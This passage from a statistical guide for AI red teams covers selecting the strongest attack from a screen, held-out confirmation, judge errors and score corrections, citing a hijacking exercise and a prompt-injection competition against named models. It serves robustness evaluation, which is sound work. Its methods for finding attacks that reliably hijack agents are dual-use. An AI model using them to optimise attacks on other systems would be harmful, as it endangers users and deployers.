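For 20 attacks, a δ of 20 points and a required probability of 95%, the team needs about 80 tasks per attack, or 1,600 runs in total, if the weaker attacks have a true rate of 30%. With a δ of 10 points, it needs about 310 tasks per attack. Measured rates are noisier when the true rate is near 50%, so a guarantee that holds for all true rates takes up to about 10% more tasks. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) has tables for two, three, four and ten candidates, with differences from 5 to 50 points.

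Hong and colleagues warn that a method with this guarantee won't necessarily pick an attack within δ of the best when several are close together, and they cite counterexamples. A team with several near-equal front-runners should look for a method that guarantees a good selection, meaning any attack within δ of the best, with the chosen probability.

### Gupta's shortlist

Bechhofer's method gives the number of tasks to run. If the budget is already fixed, or the screen has already happened, the team can instead work out which attacks it can safely drop. In 1956, Gupta proposed selecting a group that contains the best candidate with at least a stated probability. *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (Gupta and Panchapakesan, 1971) reviews this approach, including a version for success counts that keeps every attack whose number of successes is within *D* of the highest.

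The team chooses the smallest *D* that keeps the best attack with the required probability in the hardest case, where all the attacks are equally strong and the "best" is just one of them, labelled in advance. For 20 attacks on ten tasks each and a probability of 90%, *D* is 5. If the top attack succeeded on six tasks, the team must keep every attack that succeeded at least once. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so a ten-task screen rules out almost no attacks except those that never work.

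With 100 tasks per attack, *D* is about 16 or 17. In the example with one attack at 50% and 19 at 30%, the shortlist would typically contain seven or eight of the 20 attacks, even though the strongest attack comes first in 98% of such screens. It is this long because the rule's guarantee holds without assuming any gap between the attacks. When all the attacks are equal, the average length can reach the required probability times *K*, or 18 of the 20 here.

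The length of the shortlist shows how much the screen has settled, and the attacks on it are sensible candidates for a second round.

### Spending more runs on the leaders

Both methods so far run every attack equally often, including those that have plainly failed. Researchers who study best-arm identification look for better ways to divide the runs. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each attack is treated as an arm that pays out at an unknown rate, and the goal is to find the one with the highest rate.

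The difficulty of the problem depends on the sum of the inverse squared gaps,

H = Σ 1/Δ<sub>*i*</sub>²,

where Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the gap between the strongest attack and attack *i*, and the sum covers all the others. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that with a fixed number of runs *T*, no strategy can guarantee an error probability below roughly exp(−*T*/(H log *K*)) on every problem of difficulty H. A harder problem therefore needs proportionally more runs for the same guarantee. The bound shows how the cost grows, but it is too loose for calculating the size of a particular screen.

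With 19 attacks that each trail by 20 points, H is 19/0.2² = 475. If one of them trails by 2 points instead, it alone contributes 2,500, more than five times the original total. Most of the runs needed to find the very best attack can therefore go to separating two nearly tied attacks, where a mistake hardly matters. For this reason, some research, including *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) and *Box Thirding* (2026), aims only to find an arm close to the best.

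Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in 2013, is one of the simplest strategies and comes close to the theoretical limit.

1. Divide the total number of runs equally among the rounds. The number of rounds is log<sub>2</sub> *K*, rounded up.
2. In each round, divide that round's runs equally among the attacks still in contention, and run them on new tasks.
3. Keep the better half, rounded up, judged on that round's results alone.
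4. Stop when one attack is left.

For 20 attacks, log<sub>2</sub> 20 is about 4.3, so there are five rounds. With 1,000 runs, each round gets 200.

| Round | Attacks left | New tasks per attack | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 | 66 | 198 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The two finalists each get 236 runs. An equal division of the same budget would give every attack 50.

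Whether halving helps depends on the pool of attacks. With one attack at 50% and 19 at 30%, halving picks the strong attack about 84% of the time, compared with 83% for an equal division. Halving's weak point is the first round, a ten-task screen that eliminates the strong attack in 11% of cases. With 2,000 runs, halving does slightly worse than an equal division, picking the strong attack about 95% of the time compared with 98%.

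Halving does much better when most attacks in the pool rarely succeed. Suppose one attack succeeds 40% of the time, three succeed 30% of the time and the other 16 succeed only 2% of the time. With 1,000 runs, an equal division picks the strongest attack about 70% of the time, because it spends 800 runs on the 16 weak attacks. Halving removes most of the weak attacks in the first two rounds and picks the strongest about 85% of the time. Many red-team pools probably look more like this one.

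The standard version also ignores the results of earlier rounds when deciding which candidates to eliminate. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) includes a variant that uses all the data so far. There, an eliminated candidate gets no further runs but can still be the final pick, so bad luck in round one doesn't completely rule out a strong attack. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) adapts halving to candidates whose results are not equally noisy, such as attacks with success rates of 2% and 50%.

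Halving needs more distinct tasks than dividing the runs equally among the attacks. Even if all the attacks in a round share the same tasks, halving uses 236 tasks over its five rounds, compared with 50 for equal division. If tasks take a lot of work to write, that extra work could outweigh the saving in runs.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) also divides attempts adaptively, among ten attack styles, but its goal is to succeed as often as possible. That doesn't require a reliable estimate for the styles that get few attempts.

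### What halving does to the scores

Scores from adaptive testing can't be taken at face value. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) proved in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* that under sequential halving, the score of an eliminated candidate is too low on average and the score of the chosen candidate is too high. In the first example, the 50% attack is the strongest, but when it is eliminated in round one, it has succeeded on only 24% of its tasks on average, so a reader who relied on that score would wrongly dismiss it.

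Shin and colleagues also show that if a candidate is chosen without regard to its results, its final score, averaged over all possible screens, is below its true rate. An attack that starts with bad luck is dropped and keeps its low score, while one that starts with good luck gets more runs, which bring its score back towards its true rate.

The final table therefore exaggerates the gap between the winner and the attacks that dropped out. Reporting the number of runs beside each score at least shows which scores are based on ten tasks and which on 236. The winner still needs to be retested on held-out tasks, as it would after an ordinary screen.

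### A table for planning

The last table gives the probability that the strongest attack ranks first in a screen where every attack is tried on the same number of tasks. It assumes one run per task, random tie-breaking and a true success rate of 30% for all the weaker attacks. The figures are accurate to within about one percentage point.

| Attacks | Gap | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 200 tasks | 400 tasks |
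|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 points | 68% | 85% | 93% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 | 10 points | 39% | 65% | 81% | 94% | over 99% |
| 20 | 10 points | 15% | 38% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 100 | 10 points | 5% | 18% | 37% | 68% | 94% |
| 2 | 20 points | 82% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 20 points | 59% | 94% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 20 points | 32% | 83% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
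| 100 | 20 points | 14% | 66% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

To use the table, a team finds the row for its pool and the smallest gap that matters to it, then reads across to the probability it needs. The columns apply when each attack has its own tasks. If the attacks share tasks and their results have a correlation of *r*, the team can multiply the number of tasks by about 1 − *r*. Real pools usually need fewer tasks than the table lists, because some rivals trail the best attack by more than the gap.

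The table also shows the effect of spreading a fixed budget over more attacks. With 1,000 runs and a 20-point gap, a team that screens 100 attacks on ten tasks each will find the strongest 14% of the time. If it screens 20 attacks on 50 tasks each, it will find the strongest of those 20 in 83% of cases. But if the team chose the 20 at random from the 100, they would include the strongest attack only one time in five, so the overall chance of finding it would be about 17%. Cutting the pool helps much more if the team has good reason, from earlier tests or knowledge of the target, to expect the strongest attack among those it keeps.

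## Confirming the chosen attack on held-out tasks

A team can use a screen to choose which attack to pursue, but the winner's screening score is too high to report. The most reliable remedy is to run the winner again on held-out tasks, which played no part in developing, tuning or choosing it. This works after any screen, including an adaptive one such as halving, and the team doesn't need to know how many variants it tried or how strongly their results were correlated.

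### The procedure

The team has to set the held-out tasks aside before anyone starts writing attacks.

1. Write the full list of tasks and divide it at random into a screening part and a held-out part.
2. Develop, tune and compare attacks on the screening part only. The people who write the attacks should not see the held-out tasks.
3. Choose one attack and freeze it, together with its settings. Freeze the analysis too, including the target's configuration, the number of tries per task, the judge, the cutoff for success and the method for calculating the interval.
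4. Run the frozen attack once on the held-out part. (For an at-least-once rate over ten tries, this means ten tries on each task.)
5. Report that score, whatever it turns out to be.

Luck on the held-out tasks cannot influence which attack wins, because the team has already made its choice. The winner is now in the same position as an attack that someone named in advance. If *w* is the winner and T<sub>*w*</sub> its true rate, then

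E[held-out score of *w*, given the screen] = T<sub>*w*</sub>.

The equation holds however long the search was, and even if the team tuned the attack to quirks of the screening tasks, since those quirks don't help it on new tasks. The random split matters because if a team screens on the first 50 tasks it wrote and confirms on the next 50, the attack's success rate may drop only because the later tasks were harder.

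The team should not pool the two rounds to gain precision. In the earlier example, where 20 attacks all have a true rate of 30%, the winner averages 5.8 successes on its ten screening tasks and would average 15 on 50 held-out tasks. Pooling gives 20.8 out of 60, or about 35%, which is still 5 percentage points above the true rate.

### Telling luck from overfitting

If the winning attack scores 60% in the screen and 40% on held-out tasks, the team can look for the cause of the 20-point drop by rerunning the attack several times on the screening tasks. This removes the luck of single runs but keeps any advantage the attack has on those particular tasks.

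Some of that advantage can arise without any tuning, because an attack may win a screen partly by drawing tasks that suit it. Suppose each attack had its own tasks and ran once on each. If the winner's screening score was S and its true rate is *p*, a rerun on the same tasks should average

*p* + *c*(S − *p*),

where *c* is the share of a single run's variance that comes from differences between tasks. In the example with 20 equal attacks, the top score averages 58%. With *c* at 0.5, a rerun on the same ten tasks would average 44%, and new tasks would bring the score down to 30%. With *c* at 0.9, the rerun would average 55%. A team that only repeated its runs on the old tasks would then think it had confirmed the 58%.

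The formula also helps to detect tuning. Suppose the 60% came from 50 screening tasks, the 40% from 200 held-out tasks, and *c* is 0.3. Without tuning, reruns on the screening tasks should average about 46%. If ten reruns of each screening task average 57% instead, only 3 points of the 20-point drop came from lucky runs. A lucky draw of tasks would explain about 6 more, and the remaining 11 suggest that the attack became specialised to the screening tasks during tuning. The 11-point estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of about 4 points.

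The number to report is still the held-out 40%. The diagnosis is useful for planning because more repetitions would have reduced the effect of luck in single runs, but only more varied screening tasks would have reduced the specialisation.

### How many tasks to hold out

The held-out score measures only one attack, so the usual margin of ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) applies when the attack is run once on each of *n* independently drawn tasks. The last column uses the exact binomial method instead.

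| Held-out tasks | 95% margin at a rate of 40% | 95% margin at a rate of 10% | Upper limit if no task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points | 7.1% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points | 3.6% |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points | 1.8% |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points | 0.9% |

A held-out set of 50 tasks can show that an attack works often, but not whether its rate is nearer 30% or 50%.

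Confirmation uses few runs because it tests only one attack. Suppose a team has 150 tasks and 20 attacks, one with a true success rate of 50% and the rest with 30%. Screening on 50 tasks and confirming on 100 takes 1,100 runs. The screen picks the strongest attack 83% of the time, and the final margin of error is about 10 points. Screening on 100 tasks and confirming on 50 takes 2,050 runs. The screen then picks the strongest attack 98% of the time, but the margin of error grows to 14 points. A team that is short of runs should therefore prefer the larger held-out set. If runs are plentiful and tasks are scarce, the choice depends on whether it matters more to find the strongest attack or to measure the selected attack's success rate precisely.

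### The US hijacking exercise

The exercise CAISI published in January 2025 followed the central steps of this procedure. Its strongest new attack had an 81% success rate on workplace tasks that the red team had held out, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

CAISI gives no task counts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 81%. But even a small held-out set would have been enough to show a large difference. For example, if an attack succeeded on 16 of 20 independent tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 56% to 94%.

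The split covered the errands the user gives the agent. CAISI doesn't mention a similar split of the malicious goals, so the same goals may have appeared on both sides. In that case, the 81% was measured on new errands with familiar goals, and the attack could do worse with a goal the red team had not considered.

CAISI also tried the new attacks in the travel, messaging and banking environments, and they succeeded there too. This was a harder test than the held-out tasks because the team had developed the attacks only for the workplace environment. The result makes it less likely that the attacks depended on some peculiarity of that environment.

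The increase from 57% to 80% in the same publication came from repeating the same attack on five malicious goals. The goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, differed greatly in severity and success rate. A team that confirms an attack on held-out tasks should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and report the rate for each goal as well as the average.

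### How a held-out test goes wrong

It is easy to overlook near-duplicate tasks on both sides of the split. If 100 tasks are really ten scenarios worded ten ways each, a random split will almost certainly put every scenario on both sides, and the held-out test will be much like a rerun on the old tasks. The team should assign whole scenarios to one side or the other. It will probably also need more scenarios, because five on each side are too few for a useful measurement. Standard task lists can also contain near-duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests, to avoid the duplicates and near-duplicates in the full version.

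Reusing the held-out tasks can also bias the result. Suppose the chosen attack scores lower than expected, so the team revises it, runs it again on the same 50 tasks and reports the better score. If both versions have a true success rate of 40% and their results are independent, the reported score will be about 4 points too high on average. The revised attack needs new held-out tasks because the team has used the original ones to choose between versions.

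Some teams test several finalists on the held-out tasks and report the highest score. If five finalists each have a true success rate of 40%, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average with 50 tasks, and about 4 points too high with 200. This error is smaller than in a large screen, but readers are likely to trust the score more because the team can truthfully say that it used held-out tasks.

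A team can test five finalists if it names its main attack beforehand or reports all five results. If it reports all five, it should widen each interval from 95% to 99%, so that all five contain their true rates at least 95% of the time, whichever attack scores highest. On 50 tasks, this raises the margin of error from 14 to 18 points. The team can also report the share of tasks that at least one finalist broke, since this doesn't require picking a winner.

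Publishing confirmed rates only when they exceed some threshold brings selection back as well, even if each test was sound.

### Repeated splitting when tasks are scarce

A team with 60 tasks may be reluctant to hold out 30 of them. Screening on 30 tasks often picks the wrong attack, measuring on the other 30 gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and a different random split might have led the team to choose another attack.

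Repeated splitting uses the tasks more efficiently, because every task helps both to choose the attack and to measure it, though never both in the same split. The team runs all its attacks on all 60 tasks, then randomly divides the results by task into two halves. It picks the strongest attack on one half and records that attack's score on the other. It repeats this with many new splits and averages the recorded scores to get the estimate.

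Different splits may pick different winners, so the average describes the method of choosing rather than one particular attack. It estimates how well an attack chosen from a 30-task screen does on new tasks. The winner on all 60 tasks should do at least slightly better on average. The attacks must also be final before the splitting starts. If the team tuned them on these 60 tasks, every half contains tasks that influenced them, and splitting can't remove the resulting bias.

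Xu and colleagues developed a version of this method, called SIREN, for comparing language models after a search for good prompts. The search uses its own tasks and ends with a frozen shortlist. SIREN then splits a separate pool of tasks, ten times in the main experiments. In each split, one half of the pool sets a weight for every candidate on the shortlist, and the other half supplies the scores that enter the weighted average. With S<sub>*k*</sub> for candidate *k*'s score on the first half, the weight is

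exp(S<sub>*k*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(S<sub>*j*</sub>/τ).

A small value of τ gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer, and a large one spreads the weight evenly.

To get the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each task contributed to the estimate through both the scores and the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers, 2,000 times, to estimate how much the result would vary with a different pool of tasks. This form of bootstrap doesn't require rerunning the search.

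In simulations with 500 test questions and equally good candidates, the top score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. With 50 candidates, the ordinary 95% interval around the top score contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval. Another simulation compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidate prompts and the other with three. Comparing top scores favoured the system with 50 candidates 94% of the time. A red team that tries 50 attacks on one target and three on another could be similarly misled about which target is weaker.

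The results on real models are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, which gave 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget. Their reference value was the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The top score was 1.85 points above that value on average, while SIREN's mean absolute error was 0.24 points. Much of the 1.85 points may therefore be a real difference between the best prompt and the mixture.

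The researchers therefore also compared each method with its own target, and the top score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. But this comparison treats the recorded scores as the true ones, so it can't measure how far the top score would fall on new questions. The simulations are better evidence for SIREN because their true values are known.

A red team should not copy the setting τ = 1 from the main experiments. Suppose one attack has a measured rate of 50% and 19 others have 30%. With τ = 1, the strongest attack gets a weight of only 6%, and the weighted average is 31%, too close to the pool's mean to serve as a worst case. With τ = 0.1, the average is still only 36%. With τ = 0.02, almost all the weight goes to the strongest attack. Such sharp selection makes the interval less reliable when the leading candidates are close. When Xu and colleagues always picked the top scorer in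 each half, their 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. For a worst-case estimate, a slightly narrow interval is still preferable to an accurate interval for a weighted average that understates the strongest attack.

SIREN also needs tasks that the search did not use, which a team with very few tasks may not have. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by repeating the whole search several times, each time leaving out a different part of the task list and testing the result on that part. Xu and colleagues ran 20 such searches for one model on the law questions. The average score was 32.4%, close to SIREN's 32.7%, though they say this doesn't establish that the methods are equivalent. A red team can repeat an automated search this way, but not a search by the same human attackers, because they will remember tasks they have already seen.

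All this evidence comes from prompts and benchmark questions, and the simulations used at least 100 questions. It is unclear how well SIREN's intervals would work for attacks on 30 or 60 tasks.

### When the winner fools the judge

Testing on held-out tasks doesn't remove judge errors that recur on those tasks. If the judge tends to mistake one attack's failures for successes, that attack has an advantage both in the screen and on the held-out tasks.

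Suppose attack A has a true success rate of 20% and attack B has a true rate of 10%. The judge recognises 90% of real successes for both. It wrongly accepts 2% of A's failures but 25% of B's, perhaps because B's failed responses are long and seem cooperative. By the judge-error formula given earlier, the measured rates are

A: 0.90 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 19.6%

B: 0.90 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 31.5%.

| Tasks per attack | Chance that B outscores A |
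|---|---|
| 10 | 73% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 200 | over 99% |

In this example, B's measured success rate exceeds A's if the judge wrongly accepts more than about 12% of B's failures. A larger screen then makes choosing B, the wrong attack, more certain. Confirming B on 200 held-out tasks would typically give a 95% interval from 25% to 38%, far above its true rate of 10%.

In a large pool, the attack with the highest measured rate is more likely than a typical attack to have benefited from such errors. Nguyen and colleagues compared judges that disagreed enough to change which attack ranked first. The attack that ranked first with the language-model judge, at 52.7%, scored only 6.7% with a trained classifier.

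Errors differ between attacks partly because an attack can make the target less competent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that attacks which get past a model's safety training tend to reduce its capabilities. The target then complies but gives a poor answer, and a judge that mainly checks for refusals counts this as a success. The existing evaluation methods in their study significantly overstated how well attacks worked, compared with human judgments.

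The wording and structure of the judge's instructions also matter. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially, even when the methods shared the same underlying model. It therefore recommends checking a judge's types of error across different attacks, not just its overall accuracy.

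The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the winning attack's held-out runs without knowing which attack produced them. If they labelled 50 of B's recorded successes, they would find only about 14 real ones. Labelling some recorded failures is also useful, because the judge misses some real successes. Using a different judge for confirmation than for screening can help, but only if the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

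When the target can use software, a program can sometimes check directly whether the target carried out the harmful action. The competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* used such checks in 39 of its 41 scenarios. In most of them, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack, so part of the verdict still depended on a model that an attack could fool.

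### Attacks chosen on one target and used on another

Teams often reuse successful attacks to compare targets, such as an old and a new version of a model. The comparison is unfair if the team chose the attacks because those attacks had succeeded against one of the targets.

Suppose targets X and Y are equally robust. A team has collected 90 attacks that succeeded on X and ten that succeeded on Y. When it reruns all 100 on both targets, each attack succeeds 60% of the time on the target where the team found it and 30% of the time on the other. The overall success rate is then 57% on X and 33% on Y, only because the team found more of its attacks on X.

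The 2026 competition with 13 target models shows how much such choices can matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports 8,648 successful attempts. The organisers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and reran them on all the models that could handle them, including those where they had first succeeded.

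The repeat runs on the original models are direct evidence of selection luck in real attacks. Every attack had a recorded success on its original model, but many failed the second time. The organisers report that at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models, a similar share to several weaker models. Since the scenarios hadn't changed, the failures came from randomness in the target or the judge. New scenarios might have lowered the rates further.

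The order of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable during the competition, where 8.5% of attempts succeeded. In the reruns its rate was 45%, below the 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and the 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate both times, 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% in the reruns. All the rerun rates were much higher because the organisers reran only attacks that had already worked somewhere.

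Attacks taken from earlier successes against a model can account for much of its attack success rate in the rerun. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. If half of those worked again, they would make up about a third of the roughly 67 successful attacks against it, and excluding all 44 would then lower its rate from 2.5% to 1.7%.

The organisers also ran the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, and the organisers describe the model as substantially more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because only the older one had attacks in the collection that were chosen for their success on it. There can be at most 369 of these, nine for each of the 41 scenarios. Even if all 369 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the other attacks would still be about 36%, so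 this bias can't explain most of the difference.

However, the 16% is not a worst-case rate for Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had developed attacks for that model. The hijacking exercise showed how much developing attacks for a particular model can change the rate.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists among its key findings that attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred much better than the others. The 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while practically none of those found on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Selection probably contributes too, because a success against a model that resists 99.5% of attempts is stronger evidence of a good attack than a success against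 a weaker model. The organisers also note that participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model to others, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

The collection contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The organisers removed only exact repeats, and the largest family they identified has 63 nearly identical attacks. They also ran each attack only once per model, which they acknowledge can give unreliable results.

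A team comparing two targets with existing attacks should use ones it didn't find on either target. To compare worst cases, it should put the same effort into developing attacks for each target, then test each target's top-scoring attack on the same held-out tasks.

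## Correcting the score when no new runs can be made

A team may be unable to rerun its highest-scoring attack because the developer has withdrawn the target or the budget is spent, and a reader may have only a published table. Several statistical methods can still correct that attack's score using the original screening results. These methods rest on different assumptions and give widely different corrections when the screen is small.

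An invented screen will serve as the example throughout. Twenty attacks each ran once on their own ten tasks.

| Successes out of 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The pool averages 30% and the winner scored 60%. The formula given earlier gives an inflation of 22 points, so simple subtraction leaves 38%.

### Shrinking the score towards the pool's average

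Shrinkage removes the part of the winner's lead over the pool that is estimated to be luck. It uses the same two quantities as the inflation formula: the noise *s* in one attack's score and the spread *t* of the true rates.

1. Calculate the noise variance. At a rate of 30% on ten tasks, *s*² is 30 × 70 / 10 = 210 squared percentage points.
2. Calculate the variance of the 20 measured rates, which is 316.
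3. Subtract the first from the second. This gives a *t*² of 106, or a *t* of about 10 points.
4. Multiply the winner's lead by *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), which is 106/316, or about a third. The lead of 30 points shrinks to 10, and the corrected rate is 40%.

When *t* is exactly 10 points and *s* is 14.5, the same rule lowers a top score of 63% to 41%, which matches the winner's average true rate in the earlier calculation.

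Shrinkage can be applied without knowing how the team picked the attack. If the assumed distribution of true rates is right, attacks that score 60% in such a screen have an average true rate of about 40%, whether or not they scored highest, because ranking first adds no information beyond the score itself.

A version for success counts adds *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to each attack's record, so *x* successes on *n* tasks become a rate of (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The total *a* + *b* equals *p*(1 − *p*)/*t*² − 1, where *p* is the pool's average. If *p* is 30% and *t* is 10 points, each attack gets 20 extra tasks, six of them successes. The winner's record becomes 12 out of 30, again 40%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 58%.

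That interval treats *t* as known, but the estimate of *t* is imprecise. The variance of 20 measured rates is typically off by about a third, and that error alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from 31% to 45%. Even if the true *t* is 10 points, the estimate of *t*² is zero or negative in about 15% of screens with 20 attacks and about 40% of screens with five. When that happens, the method assigns every attack the pool's average.

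The result also depends on which attacks are included in the pool. If a team drops the two attacks that never succeeded because it believes they can't work on this target, the estimate of *t* falls below 4 points and the winner's corrected rate falls to 35%.

Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest, which is the case a red team cares about most. Suppose one attack has a true rate of 50% and the other 19 have 30%. The true rates then have a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so shrinkage turns a score of 50% on ten tasks into an estimate of 33%. If the team has outside reasons to think that one attack is exceptional, it shouldn't shrink that attack's score towards the others.

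Shrinkage keeps the attacks in the same order if they were all tested on the same number of tasks, but it can change the order if the numbers differ, because each attack then has its own *s*. If *t* is 10 points, for example, a score of 60% on ten tasks shrinks to 40%, while a score of 50% on 200 tasks shrinks to 48%, so the second attack is the better candidate for the worst case.

The corrected 40% estimates the winner's true rate. A claim about the worst attack in the pool should instead use the true rate of the strongest candidate, which is about 49% by the earlier formula (the pool's average plus *m* × *t*). This is why Berman and colleagues recommend matching the correction to the aim. In their simulations of two-treatment experiments, the uncorrected ranking worked best for choosing a treatment. For predicting the chosen treatment's value, splitting the data worked best when the treatments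 were similar, and making no correction worked best when they were far apart.

### A lower bound that holds for every attack

A team may only need to show that its attack works at least some of the time. For an attack named in advance, six successes in ten runs give an exact one-sided 95% lower bound of about 30%. For the winner of a screen, a bound calculated this way exceeds the true rate far more often than the intended 5% of the time. In the earlier case of 20 attacks that each have a true rate of 30%, it is too high in 62% of screens.

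The simplest repair, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of attacks. With 20 attacks, each gets a bound with an error rate of 0.25%, so the chance that any of the bounds is too high is at most 5%. For six successes in ten, the bound falls to about 17%. If all 20 attacks are equally effective, the highest-scoring attack's bound is too high in only about 3% of screens.

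Because all the bounds hold simultaneously, the team can choose any attack for any reason, such as the severity of the harm, and its bound still applies. The bounds hold however the attacks are correlated, but they are lower than necessary when the attacks resemble one another. In the August preprint on prompt selection, adjusting for the raw number of candidates overcorrected. The count must include abandoned variants, as in the inflation formula. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the bound drops to about 12%, so a moderate error in the count has a limited effect.

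The upper end needs no such correction if all attacks ran on the same number of tasks. The strongest candidate's score can't exceed the winner's, so an upper limit calculated from the winner's score is at least as high as one calculated from the strongest candidate's. The ordinary 95% upper limit for six successes in ten is 85%, which holds for both the winner and the strongest candidate. A team could therefore say with 90% confidence that the winner's true rate lies between 17% and 85%.

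A less obvious weakness of simultaneous bounds is that they reach their stated coverage on average over all screens, but have lower coverage in the screens where the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a pool in which one candidate was truly better than the others by four standard errors. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal 90% coverage contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an inferior candidate had won. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those cases. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that a team that has picked the wrong winner is also likely to be wrong about how good that candidate is.

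### Conditioning on having won

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed a method that avoids this weakness. It calculates the interval from how the winner's score would vary among only those screens in which the same attack wins. Neufeld and colleagues explain the version for independent, normally distributed scores, where the winner's score cannot fall below the runner-up's.

In the example, the floor is 50%. By the normal approximation, an attack with a true rate of 30% would reach 60% in about 2% of all screens, but in about 23% of the screens where it beats 50%. Once we know the attack won, its score of 60% is therefore weak evidence against a true rate of 30%.

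The lower bound is the true rate at which this second probability falls to 5%. Here the probability is still 6% at a true rate of zero, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low is about 51%, a much smaller correction than shrinkage makes.

The interval is so wide because the lead is so small. A weak attack that wins by luck will usually win narrowly, so a narrow win is consistent with almost any low true rate. As the lead approaches zero, both ends of the interval approach minus infinity. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that such intervals are infinitely wide on average. The problem is even clearer when successes are counted in whole numbers, because any attack that beats a runner-up with five successes must have at least six, however low its true rate.

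When the winner has a clear lead, the method barely lowers the bound. If the winner and runner-up had scored 60% and 50% on 100 tasks each, the conditional lower bound would be about 51%, compared with 52% for an ordinary interval. The method suits large screens with an obvious winner, where the ordinary interval is already nearly right.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also proposed a hybrid that is less sensitive to near ties. It conditions on the win but restricts the true rates to a wide simultaneous interval. If the team reserves a tenth of its 5% error for that interval, the lower bound in the example is about 12% by the normal approximation, instead of negative. That is still below the plain Bonferroni bound of 17%, because the hybrid uses most of its error for conditioning, which helps little when the lead is one success. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid was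 more stable than resampling methods but gave wider intervals than necessary. The hybrid also lacks the exact guarantee for the particular attack that won.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep that guarantee by choosing the winner partly at random. An attack with score S is chosen with a probability proportional to

exp(S/(τ × *D*)),

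where *D* is the standard deviation of the scores and τ controls the randomness. A team sets τ to *q*/ln *K*, with *K* the number of attacks. This guarantees that the chosen attack's measured score is on average at most *q* standard deviations below the top score.

The random draw replaces the hard cutoff at the runner-up's score with a gradual one. An attack that scores just below the runner-up still has some chance of being chosen, so a narrow win no longer pushes the interval towards minus infinity. In an example by Bakshi and colleagues with normally distributed data, the intervals from plain conditioning were about six times as long as theirs.

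In the common example, raising *q* from 0.5 to 1 lifts the lower bound from below zero to roughly 10%, but reduces the chance that the draw picks the top scorer from 89% to 55%. When the draw at *q* = 1 doesn't pick the top scorer, it usually picks one of the four runners-up. The team must accept the first draw, since repeating it until the top scorer comes up would bring the selection problem back.

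For success counts, Bakshi and colleagues prove that the method works only as the number of observations grows. Ten tasks are probably too few to rely on it.

### Repeating the screen on paper

A bootstrap imitates new screens by drawing tasks at random from the old one. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use a version that draws fewer tasks than the original test contained. They developed it for leaderboards of AI models, so their evidence concerns competing models on benchmark questions rather than attacks. (This is a separate study from the one that introduced SIREN.)

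For a screen with *N* tasks, the correction has five steps.

1. Choose a smaller number *m*. The default is *N*<sup>0.9</sup>, rounded down, which gives 268 tasks out of 500, 33 out of 50 and seven out of ten.
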